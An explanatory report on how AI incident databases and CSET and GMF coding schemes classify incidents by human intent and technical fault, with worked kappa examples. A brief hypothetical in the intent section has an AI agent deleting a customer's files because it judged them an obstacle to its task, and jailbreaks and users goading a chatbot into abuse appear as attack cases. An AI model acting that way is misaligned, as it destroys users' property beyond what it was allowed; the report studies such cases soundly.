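# Classifying real AI incidents by human intent and system fault, and where raters disagree

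## What incident records contain and how agreement between raters is measured

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, or comes close to doing so. Since 2018 several public databases have collected such events, mostly from the news. People who use the records usually want to sort them by cause, according to whether somebody intended the harm and whether the system failed. This can quickly become difficult. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it invents some, which the lawyer cites in a brief without checking. It is hard to say whether the lawyer or the system was at fault, because the chatbot produced the falsehood but the lawyer put it before a judge.

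An incident's classification depends partly on the coding scheme, which is the set of fields, permitted labels and definitions for describing incidents. It also depends on the rater, the person or language model that reads the reports and picks the labels, and on the information available in the record.

### From a news report to a record

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as a news article or court filing, from an incident ID, which is the editors' own short account of the event. Volunteers submit most of the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

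An editor asks five questions about each submission: whether there is a specific event, whether anyone can identify an AI system in it, whether that system helped to produce the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one. A fabricated case citation in a filed brief counts as an incident, but one that the lawyer catches in a private draft normally does not.

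If the event qualifies and has no record yet, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and fills in fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. A later lawsuit over the same event goes into the existing record as another report. The record relies on the sources' allegations, which AIID does not adjudicate. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave speculative motives and their own interpretation of intent out of the description. Their example title for a court case names the law firm and the motion and adds only that the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". A rater assigning an intent label therefore has to infer it from the attached reports.

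The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mostly automates the building of its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its supplier, the news-tracking platform Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". Under the procedure in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as of September 2025, a small language model first discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model then uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Finally, the models classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

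Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type and severity of the harm, using three articles that the pipeline picks by the ranking of their outlets. It does this once, when the event enters the monitor. New articles can join an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to show up as separate events. This makes intent harder to classify, because what a person knew or wanted may come out only in an investigation or trial months later.

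The third large collection is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public resource. Like AIID, it draws mainly on news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). It also accepts public submissions. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy. A controversy over an opaque algorithm can therefore enter AIAAIC on grounds that would not satisfy AIID's five questions.

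### What counts as an incident

AIID has covered deliberate harm from the start, and it chose the word "incident" to include it. In the slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), AIID's presenters recalled looking for a name in 2018 and rejecting "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those words leave out intended harms.

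The definitions differ on other points. AIID's covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, and editors file a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue". The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm of four kinds: to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives AIAAIC's definition as a sudden event that has come to public notice, amounts to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and has caused or might cause harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives a version that includes suddenness and public notice but does not mention harm.

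In one case from AIID's guide, a fraudster clones a voice, and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. AIID records this as a near harm, and therefore an incident, because something outside the system prevented the harm. If a built-in safeguard had prevented it, AIID would usually record nothing. Under the OECD's definitions, the interrupted transfer fits better as a hazard. The invented citation did burden a court and the other party. AIID accepts that burden as harm, but it is hard to fit into the OECD's four kinds of harm.

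The collections also differ in size. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. For AIAAIC, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports 1,009 incidents and 411 issues as of September 2024. The OECD's total is larger partly because its method can split one story into several entries and lets in trend pieces that describe no single event. To merge the three sources in *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD's entries for harm that had occurred, then removed duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD.

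These databases cover only part of all AI harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, somebody must notice a harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it before a database can include it. Acute, dramatic events reported in English are the most likely to be included. The share of incidents classed as "intentional" in any of these databases therefore describes only the recorded incidents, and it can change with the definition used even if all raters agree.

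### Several schemes in one database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not impose a single way of classifying causes. Its *List of taxonomies* includes three applied schemes. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concentrates on harms, while Goals, Methods, and Failures concentrates on technical causes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's scheme has separate fields for who caused a harm and whether it was intentional. Each scheme's contributors, not AIID, are responsible for its content.

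*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argues that the database should hold several views of the same incident because reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying it differently. At that time, CSET had applied its first taxonomy to every incident AIID had admitted, with a changing group of Georgetown students filling in the fields. The database then grew too large to label this way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted just over 750 incidents, about half the 2026 total, and Sidhu and colleagues report that no scheme now covers the whole collection. Anyone comparing two schemes on AIID data therefore has to check first that both sets of raters labelled the same incidents.

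### Four questions behind the word "intent"

A single intent field can cover at least four questions, and the same case may get a different answer to each.

The plainest question about intent is whether a person wanted the harm, as the voice-cloning fraudster did. A separate question is whether the person expected it. Suppose a company installs a hiring tool after its own tests have shown that the tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The company wants fast hiring and doesn't want the discrimination, but it expects the discrimination and goes ahead. Criminal law uses "purpose" for wanting a harm and "knowledge" for expecting it. A field that offers only "intentional" and "unintentional" doesn't make this distinction, so two careful raters could classify the company differently.

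A separate question is whether the system behaved as designed. Atherton and McGregor note that a deepfake in a scam can be misuse even if the tool that generated it worked exactly as its makers planned, so intended harm can occur without a system fault. They also give the example of an attacker who manipulates a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of an account. In that case, the attacker intended the harm and the chatbot did something its owner never meant it to do.

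A system can depart from its design without acting towards a goal, so raters have to judge the two separately. For example, two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with real permissions, might each delete a customer's files, one because it misread a folder name and the other because it worked out that the files were blocking its task. Both departed from their design, but only the second deleted the files in pursuit of a goal. The test is whether the harmful act served a goal. Having an objective is not enough, because the OECD defines every AI system as working "for explicit or implicit objectives". To establish whether the act served a goal, a rater would want the agent's logs, which news articles rarely reproduce.

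The literature on AI risk uses two terms that overlap with these questions. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. Misalignment is harm that arises because an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not want.

The label "intentional" does not specify whose intention the rater had in mind. It could be a person's or, in a scheme that allows it, the system's. When several people or organizations are involved, the answer can also depend on which one the rater considers. Allmendinger and colleagues mention an incident in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, consistent with its guide, which counts attackers who use a system as deployers. A rater asked whether "the deployer" intended the harm would answer yes for the hackers and no for Meta. Allmendinger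 and colleagues preferred the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer and did not rely on the database's labels.

"Unintentional" is even vaguer. It can cover a misaligned agent whose developers did not intend its behavior, a camera that failed in the rain, a lawyer who did not check a citation and, on one reading, the company with the hiring tool. Some incidents, such as the manipulated support chatbot, are mixed cases, in which human intent and a system fault both contributed or people dispute which did. A scheme that requires exactly one label forces the rater to choose, but Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping lenses, so a single record can fall under more than one.

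### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

If the categories are this unclear, raters should disagree, which can be tested by having two raters label the same incidents independently. Exact match is the share of ratings on which they chose the same label. It is easy to understand but can be very misleading, because two raters who label at random will agree some of the time, and very often if both favour the same label.

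Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the exact match. "Expected" is the agreement that chance would produce if each rater used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned labels without looking at the incidents. Multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding up the products gives this value. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

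Suppose two raters label 100 incidents as intentional or unintentional and agree on 90. If each uses the two labels equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If each instead labels 90 of the incidents unintentional and they still agree on 90, the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

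| | Both labels equally common | "Unintentional" used 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose "intentional" | 45 | 5 |
| Both raters chose "unintentional" | 45 | 85 |
| Raters disagreed | 10 | 10 |
| Exact match | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The counts explain the drop. In the first column, at least one rater saw intent in 55 incidents, and both saw it in 45 of them. In the second, at least one rater saw intent in 15 incidents, and both saw it in only 5. The raters in the second column agree on the many ordinary accidents but disagree on most of the few incidents where either saw intent, which the 90% figure does not show. If one rater labels every incident "unintentional" without reading it and the other gives that label to 90 incidents out of 100, the exact match is still 90%, but kappa is 0.

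Some statisticians object that kappa is too harsh when one label dominates, since a few ratings can then change it a lot. This is a fair complaint about small samples, and a reason to consider the exact match rate, kappa and the frequency of each label together. A kappa of 0.44 could come from raters who are confused about all the labels or from raters who differ over a few rare cases.

Two measures related to kappa appear in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance but works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and treats disagreements between closer ratings as smaller, so "low" against "medium" counts less than "low" against "high".

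All these measures need the raters' independent choices. Raters often then discuss their differences and settle on a consensus label. That label may well be better, but agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the categories were beforehand.

Allmendinger and colleagues had one large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label every incident and a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label a fixed tenth of them. Over three runs, the kappa between the models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer, which depends on who was using the system. Their codebook has no label for intent, so the high values do not carry over to judgments of intent. Both models come from Anthropic and may share blind spots, which would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. On 100 incidents, the larger model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92 across the labels.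 This partly addresses the concern about shared blind spots, but it measures agreement with only one person's reading.

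## CSET's two questions about intent

Georgetown's CSET has written two schemes for the AI Incident Database and changed the question about intent in the second. CSET's team used the first scheme, which dates from 2021, to code 100 incidents (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). The coding took about a year, and the team drew on it to write the replacement, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID. The database calls the two schemes CSETv0 and CSETv1.

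Annotators using CSETv0 decided whether the system had behaved as somebody responsible for it expected, while those using CSETv1 decided whether somebody had made or deployed it to do harm. Many systems behave as expected and still cause harm that nobody intended, so the answer for the same incident can be yes under CSETv0 and no under CSETv1.

The two schemes are easy to mix up on the AI Incident Database's website. Its *CSETv0* page opens with the same text as the CSETv1 pages, which introduces "the second edition of the CSET incident taxonomy". But the fields below that text belong to the older scheme. Their wording differs from CSETv1's, and the counts for intent add up to 100, the number Hoffmann and Frase give for the first edition.

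### Did the system behave as expected?

CSETv0's field is called "Probable level of intent" and has three labels.

| Label | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The harm certainly or very probably arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | 72 |
| Unclear | The evidence is contradictory or too thin for either of the other labels | 24 |
| Deliberate or expected | The system certainly or very probably acted more or less as expected, from the viewpoint of at least one party responsible for it | 4 |

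Despite the field's name, the definitions describe the system's behaviour, not anyone's attitude to the harm. "Deliberate or expected" plainly applies to the company whose own tests predicted that its hiring tool would reject qualified women. But it also seems to fit a company that ran no tests, as long as the tool ranked applicants by the company's chosen criteria. It would cover a swindler who wanted the harm, a manager who foresaw it and one who never thought about it.

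How an incident's intent is classified depends heavily on who counts as responsible. A neighbouring field defines the responsible parties as those with operational control over the system, or with control over the people who had it, and allows up to three. The developer has a separate field, so a firm that sold its software years ago and no longer runs it may not count. It is also unclear whether a member of the public typing into a chatbot has "operational control" of the system.

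The labels can also overlap. "Deliberate or expected" applies if even one responsible party expected the behaviour, while the definition of "accident" does not specify who has to be surprised. Suppose a police force buys face recognition software and sets the matching threshold far below the developer's recommendation, knowing this will produce more false matches. A false match then leads to a wrongful arrest. The police expected this behaviour but the developer did not, so an annotator could defend either label.

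Four incidents out of 100 is surprisingly few for such a broad definition. Most of the sample may have been malfunctions, which is plausible for 2021, before image, voice and text generators were in wide use. Or the annotators may have read "deliberate or expected" as "deliberate" and left out cases where a system simply worked as expected. The counts fit both explanations. Another 24 incidents were unclear, so with better evidence the number of deliberate or expected incidents could have been anywhere from 4 to 28.

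### Did somebody make it to do harm?

For CSETv1, annotators answered a different question: "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page adds a second step. If the system was designed to do harm, the annotator also records whether the reported harm was the one the system was expected to perform or a different, unexpected one. CSET put the full coding rules in an annotation guide dated July 2023. The definition itself distinguishes three outcomes:

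- Nobody designed the system to do harm.
- Somebody designed it to do harm, and it caused the harm intended.
- Somebody designed it to do harm, and it caused some other harm.

An autonomous weapon that strikes its target falls under the second outcome, and one that strikes its own side falls under the third. CSETv1 is more informative here than CSETv0, which would count the friendly-fire incident as an accident because the weapon acted unexpectedly, putting it in the same category as a delivery robot that rolls into a pond.

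The question asks about systems that somebody "developed or deployed" to do harm, but its definition covers only systems "designed" to do harm. Often different people are responsible for design and deployment. An annotator who follows the question has to consider what the deployer wanted, while one who follows the definition needs to consider only the developer's intent.

CSET's other writing does not settle which reading it intended. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* describes intentional harm as including both weapons built to injure a target and criminal misuse of an ordinary system. Under the narrow reading, the CSETv1 field excludes that criminal misuse, so anyone who used the field to count "intentional harm" in CSET's broader sense would miss most misuse.

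The mismatch matters less for CSET's own purposes. Hoffmann and Frase list "designed to be harmful" among the characteristics that CSET recorded out of interest and that don't affect whether an incident counts as AI harm. An incident counts if a person, place or thing suffered harm or the risk of it, and if that harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Neither malice nor a malfunction is required, since Hoffmann and Frase note that a system can cause harm while working and being operated as intended. A wrong answer about intent would therefore not change CSET's harm totals, which may be why CSET refined this definition less than those for harm.

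### Three cases under both schemes

The author, not CSET, assigned the labels in this comparison by applying the published definitions to three invented cases. An annotator using the full guide might label some of the cases differently.

**A goaded chatbot.** A company releases a chatbot for small talk, and a group of users feeds it slurs until it repeats them to strangers. Under CSETv0 the incident is an accident, because the company runs the chatbot and did not expect this. Under CSETv1 it is also unintended, because nobody developed or deployed the chatbot for abuse. Both schemes give this result even though the users wanted the chatbot to repeat the slurs. To get a different answer from CSETv0, an annotator would have to argue that the users had operational control.

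A lender's software gives low scores to people with short credit histories, as the lender specified and the law allows. The lender then refuses loans to recent immigrants who would have repaid them. The tool acted as the lender expected, so CSETv0's label is "deliberate or expected", even if the lender never thought about immigrants. Under CSETv1, the answer is no, because the lender built the tool to avoid defaults and not to hurt anyone. That answer depends on how the annotator describes the harm, because excluding good borrowers is a side effect of the tool, but refusing loans is part of its purpose.

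A fraudster uses a general-purpose voice generator to imitate a woman's son and asks her for money. Under CSETv0, the label is "deliberate or expected" whether the fraudster or the company behind the generator counts as the responsible party, because both would expect the tool to turn text into speech in a chosen voice. Under CSETv1, the answer depends on whether the annotator considers how the generator was deployed or what it was designed for. If attackers count as deployers, as they do in AIID's guide, the fraudster deployed the generator to do harm and the intended harm followed. But nobody designed the generator for fraud, so an annotator who follows the definition would answer no.

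| Case | CSETv0 | CSETv1, going by the question | CSETv1, going by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users goad a chatbot into abuse | Accident | Not for harm | Not for harm |
| A scoring tool works as designed and harms people | Deliberate or expected | Not for harm | Not for harm |
| A fraudster uses a general-purpose voice generator | Deliberate or expected | For harm, and the intended harm occurred | Not for harm |

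The scoring tool's classification changes between the two schemes, and the cloned voice's depends on how a rater reads a single field, even though the facts of each incident stay the same. A rise or fall in "intentional" incidents between CSETv0 and CSETv1 data could therefore come entirely from the wording.

Real cases are harder because people can disagree about whether a tool "worked as designed". American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Under CSETv0, a rater who regards the unequal error rates as a malfunction would call this an accident, while one who thinks COMPAS calculated its scores as its developer intended would choose "deliberate or expected".

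### Separating the maker's intent from the user's

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET paper, divides incidents more finely, into six mechanisms, and ties each form of intent to a particular party. Three mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, where the developer means the system to do harm; misuse, where only the user or operator means harm; and attacks on AI systems, where the attacker does. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a working system does harm as a side effect of the setting it is deployed in.

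This settles the cloned-voice case. Hoffmann's examples of misuse include users of the forum 4chan who made hateful imitations of celebrities in 2023 with a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs. The goaded-chatbot case, an accident under CSETv0, is now classified as intentional. Hoffmann counts "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a chatbot to break its maker's rules) as attacks, and an annotator who doubted that goading is an attack could still call it misuse.

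The scoring tool is closest to Hoffmann's example of a scheduling program at Starbucks. The program matched staff to predicted customer traffic, which left workers with short notice and hours that varied widely from week to week. Hoffmann classes this as unintentional, reasoning that Starbucks is unlikely to have deployed the program to cause hardship. Under CSETv0's definition, the incident looks "deliberate or expected", because the program did what Starbucks installed it to do.

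Hoffmann checked a random sample of 200 AIID incidents for the six mechanisms, allowing more than one per incident. AI failures were the most common, with 89. In another 48 incidents, the reports did not show whether somebody had built a model for the harmful purpose or misused an existing one, because outsiders usually cannot tell which model a system uses. This ambiguity has little effect on Hoffmann's main division, since both possibilities are intentional. It would matter much more for CSETv1's intent field on the narrow reading, where the answer is yes for a purpose-built model and no for a misused one. Hoffmann did not code the sample for that field, but extrapolating from the mechanisms suggests that almost a quarter of incidents could be undecidable even though the reports indicate that somebody intended harm.

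Hoffmann acknowledges that intent comes in degrees. Many incidents fall between the plainly deliberate and the unforeseeable, resulting from negligence or from reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. Telling these apart would require knowing how a company reached its decisions, which outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann therefore treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. CSETv0's annotators could have labeled the same cases "unclear". Hoffmann's default is a reasonable way to avoid accusing companies without proof, but it counts missing evidence as a lack of intent. The conclusion that most incidents are unintentional rests partly on this default, though the 89 failures would provide much of the support anyway.

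### Two annotators and a review

For CSETv1, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. Readers of the database can also report mistakes. The CSETv0 page uses CSETv1's introduction, so its description of this process is not good evidence of how Georgetown students applied the older scheme.

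*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted 214 incidents with CSETv1 classifications in 2024. According to the notes in CSET's repository for the scheme (CSET, 2023, later updated), the total for June 2022 to June 2024 was nearly 300, and annotation has ended. CSET did not pick these incidents at random, and Hoffmann warns that they do not represent the database at the time.

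One of CSET's aims was to reduce variation between annotators, so it broke large judgments into smaller ones. Before deciding whether an incident occurred in a domain where harm could be expected, an annotator answered eight simpler questions, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether users had access to it, and whether the incident was only a developer's test under controlled conditions. Some fields also had rules for borderline cases. For example, a scraped elbow counts as an injury. Discrimination counts only where there is clear evidence of it, and an annotator who finds conflicting accounts should mark "unsure". The published definition for the intent field includes no comparable rule about evidence.

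The editors of the database judged this approach a partial success. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures can reduce the variation between annotators but cannot remove it, in part because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. The editors credit the questions about domain and conditions in particular. They give no figure for the reduction, and their lesson is weak evidence about intent because it concerns the whole scheme, which CSET had built mainly to identify harm.

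Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often over intangible harm, such as distress or unequal treatment, than over tangible harm, and that they identified deaths most consistently. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Intent, like distress, has to be inferred from outward signs, so one would expect similar disagreement about it, but neither author reports testing this.

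At least some of the material for such a test exists, because the AI Incident Database shows individual annotators' records on its incident pages. One page covers Norman, an AI that MIT researchers trained on captions describing gruesome deaths, to demonstrate that skewed data produce skewed output. One annotator explained that the disturbing training data were an intentional part of the experiment and harmed nobody. A second wrote that no harm had occurred because the researchers had run a test and never deployed the system. Although both annotators found no harm, the intent question is still hard to answer here, because the question is whether the AI was meant to perform "the harm".

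The AI Incident Database's published summaries don't include a count of answers to the CSETv1 intent question. Its *CSETv1 Charts* page covers sectors, autonomy, the basis of unequal treatment and the domain questions, but not intent. Neither CSET's reports nor the editors' paper gives an exact-match rate or a kappa for the field. Anyone who wanted either figure would have to calculate it from the individual records, using the answers annotators gave before the review.

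Even then, kappa could be high if annotators disagreed about the few deliberate cases. Suppose two annotators each classified the same 100 incidents at CSETv0's published rates, with 72 accidents, 24 unclear and 4 deliberate or expected. They agreed on everything else, but each chose a different four as deliberate or expected and called the other's four accidents. They would disagree on eight incidents, so the exact match would be 92%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04², or about 0.58, which makes kappa about 0.81. That would normally count as good agreement, even though the annotators agreed on none of the deliberate or expected cases.

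## Coding technical faults from public reports

CSET's intent fields cover what people expected or wanted, not why a system went wrong. The evidence for technical causes usually stays inside the company that built the system. Aviation companies have long had to report incidents and analyse their causes, but AI companies had no comparable duty when Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* proposed a way to infer technical causes from public reports.

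Pittaras and McGregor's scheme is called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). An annotator labels what the system was for, which technology it probably used, and which technical failures probably led to the harm. Pittaras and McGregor expect the goal to be clear in nearly every incident and the technology to be clear in many, but identifying the failure takes expert judgment. Annotators therefore start with the goal and use it to work towards the failure.

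### From the goal to the failure

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with incident 72 in the AI Incident Database. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

The goal is easy to label as "Translation", because the reports describe a translation error. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In another, a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The annotator uses the technology labels on those incidents, along with expert knowledge, to infer how translation systems tend to work. One report on this incident also mentioned that Facebook had recently switched to neural machine translation. The resulting labels are "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning",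 a family of methods that learn what a word means from the words that appear near it.

To find the failure, the annotator searches again by technology and looks at the failure labels on similar incidents. One report on the arrest explained that Arabic is hard for translation software because it has many dialects. Experts also know that translation models do worse in languages with little training text and pick up biases from their data. The annotator assigns two failure labels, "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

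Neither label covers the police's decision to arrest a man over a machine translation. GMF covers only technical causes, so the omission isn't a mistake, but a reader who sees only the GMF labels would miss a human decision that the harm depended on.

In GMF, annotators can add their own labels, each with a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. They keep labels general, such as "Clustering" rather than the name of a particular clustering algorithm. Annotating an incident took about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed, and 20 to 30 minutes when annotators also had to create them.

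### "Known" and "potential"

Annotators link each label to the passages that support it, explain their reasoning in a comment if necessary, and mark the label "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does.

The published example leaves these markings out, but they are fairly easy to guess. "Translation" would be marked known, and so perhaps would "Neural Network", because a report mentions the switch to one. "Limited Training Data" would be marked potential unless Facebook had disclosed what it trained the system on. The markings let an annotator record both limited data and biased data as potential failures, instead of having to present limited data as a fact or leave it out.

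Two potential labels on the same incident can mean that the annotator thinks both failures contributed, or that only one did and the reports don't show which. Two rival explanations can't both be more likely than not, so an annotator who can't choose between them would have to drop one or apply the definition of "potential" loosely. The comment can clear this up for someone reading a single record, but not for someone who downloads the data and counts labels.

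Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The annotators were machine learning researchers and engineers at PhD level. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for technologies and 3.78 for failures, and marked 51% of all labels as only potential.

The share of labels marked potential rather than known was probably higher for technologies and failures than for all labels combined. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were known and 49 were goals. If all the goals were known, only about 39% of the technology and failure labels were. That assumption seems reasonable, because annotators have marked a goal as potential only three times, even in the larger set now in the AI Incident Database.

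Editors can also change a marking when better evidence appears. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes how experts review labels and upgrade or downgrade them. This suits incidents whose causes emerge slowly, but someone has to revisit the record. By 2024, annotators had applied GMF to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database.

### Inferring the fault from the harm

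The main objection to GMF is that it can be circular. An annotator might read that a translation was badly wrong and conclude that the model had too little training data, with no evidence except the bad translation. Because annotators are looking for a technical failure, they could infer one from almost any harm in this way.

Using earlier incidents to label new ones can make this worse. Suppose an annotator guesses that biased data caused the Google Translate incident. The annotator then relies partly on that guess to give Facebook's system the same label, and uses both labels to support a third. Someone who later found "Distributional Bias" in three translation incidents might take this for a pattern, even though all three labels came from one guess.

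Pittaras and McGregor accept that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. They respond that GMF makes the inference visible, since readers can check the passages and the reasoning and give less weight to "potential" labels. This works if annotators reserve "known" for failures they have solid evidence for. The AI Incident Database publishes the five most common failure labels of each kind, which allows a rough check of whether they do.

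| Failure label | Incidents, "known" | Incidents, "potential" |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | 15 or fewer |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | 15 or fewer |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | 15 or fewer |
| Limited dataset | 36 or fewer | 26 |
| Incomplete data attribute capture | 36 or fewer | 20 |
| Underfitting | 36 or fewer | 15 |

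It is reassuring that limited datasets, missing data attributes and underfitting (a model too simple for its task, or trained too little) reach the top five only as potential failures, since they are hard to see from outside. Distributional bias is harder to explain, because annotators marked it as known more often than as potential, even though it is also a claim about data that outsiders rarely see.

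"Generalization failure" usually means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Annotators treated it as almost certain in 68 incidents. If a self-driving car hits an unusual obstacle, the label is probably right, but it may add little to the report of the crash. An engineer couldn't use it to decide whether to collect more data, change the model or replace a sensor. Outsiders have the least evidence for the labels that engineers would find more useful.

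More disclosure would only partly help. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that developers may lack the facts, because customers can alter a system and logs can be incomplete or destroyed. Sometimes nobody can determine whether the harm would have happened without the system. These limits are a reasonable argument for recording educated guesses, but a much weaker one for using them to calculate how often each fault causes harm, at least until somebody has tested some of the guesses by experiment.

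### Misuse and hostile input

The eight labels in the table do not include "misuse" or "adversarial input" (input designed to make a system fail). Rarer labels for either may exist, since the table covers only the most common ones and annotators can add more.

The labels "unsafe exposure or access" and "misinformation generation hazard" come closest to describing misuse. Judging by their names, an annotator could use the first for a voice generator that lets anybody imitate anybody, and the second for a chatbot that writes propaganda on request. Both labels describe the system, so if a fraudster clones a voice, the GMF record could include a fault in the voice generator but not the fraudster's intent.

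The other option is to leave such incidents out. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* concludes that annotators need not apply GMF when people used AI to do harm without any technical failing, as with deepfakes in Turkey's 2023 presidential election. This keeps the scheme consistent, but a missing GMF failure label could then mean either that the system worked properly or that nobody has coded the incident. In 2024, about three quarters of the database was still uncoded. The GMF data therefore can't show what share of incidents involved a system fault.

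Attacks on AI systems are harder to classify than deepfakes because they involve both hostile intent and a technical weakness. NIST's *AI Incident Database* slides put them in a separate class from unintentional harms and misuse. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that security incidents need their own taxonomies because general schemes for AI safety incidents are insufficient. GMF partly supports this argument. Its three sets of labels cover the system's purpose, technology and failures, so a model that an attacker fooled can get the same record as one that failed by itself, unless an annotator adds a label or comment about the attacker.

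### CSET's three kinds of failure

CSET's first scheme, CSETv0, has a much simpler field for technical causes, called "Causative factors within AI system". Its labels are fixed, and the AI Incident Database gives these definitions and counts:

| Label | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match what its designer, operator or a similar party truly intended | 45 |
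| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or its inputs, or changes in them | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | No definition given | 22 |

The counts add up to 118, but CSETv0's single-choice fields, such as intent, add up to 100, so annotators must have been able to choose several labels for an incident. If they used "unknown" only by itself, at least nine incidents had more than one cause.

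The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page confirms this. It covers Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Many news reports blamed users who had taught it to write them, much like those in the invented case of the goaded chatbot. Under CSETv0, the record has all three labels: specification, robustness and assurance.

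All three labels are easy to defend. Microsoft didn't want abusive tweets, hostile inputs produced them, and the company failed to control the chatbot while it was running. But none of the labels records that some users wanted this result. "Robustness" would apply equally to a camera that failed in the rain, because the definition covers any input or surroundings that make a system unsafe, whether or not someone created them on purpose.

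The "specification" label raises the same problem as the intent fields, because a rater has to decide whose intentions count. A cloned voice used in a scam matches the fraudster's intentions but perhaps not the developer's, so a label meant to describe a system fault depends on whose intentions the rater considers.

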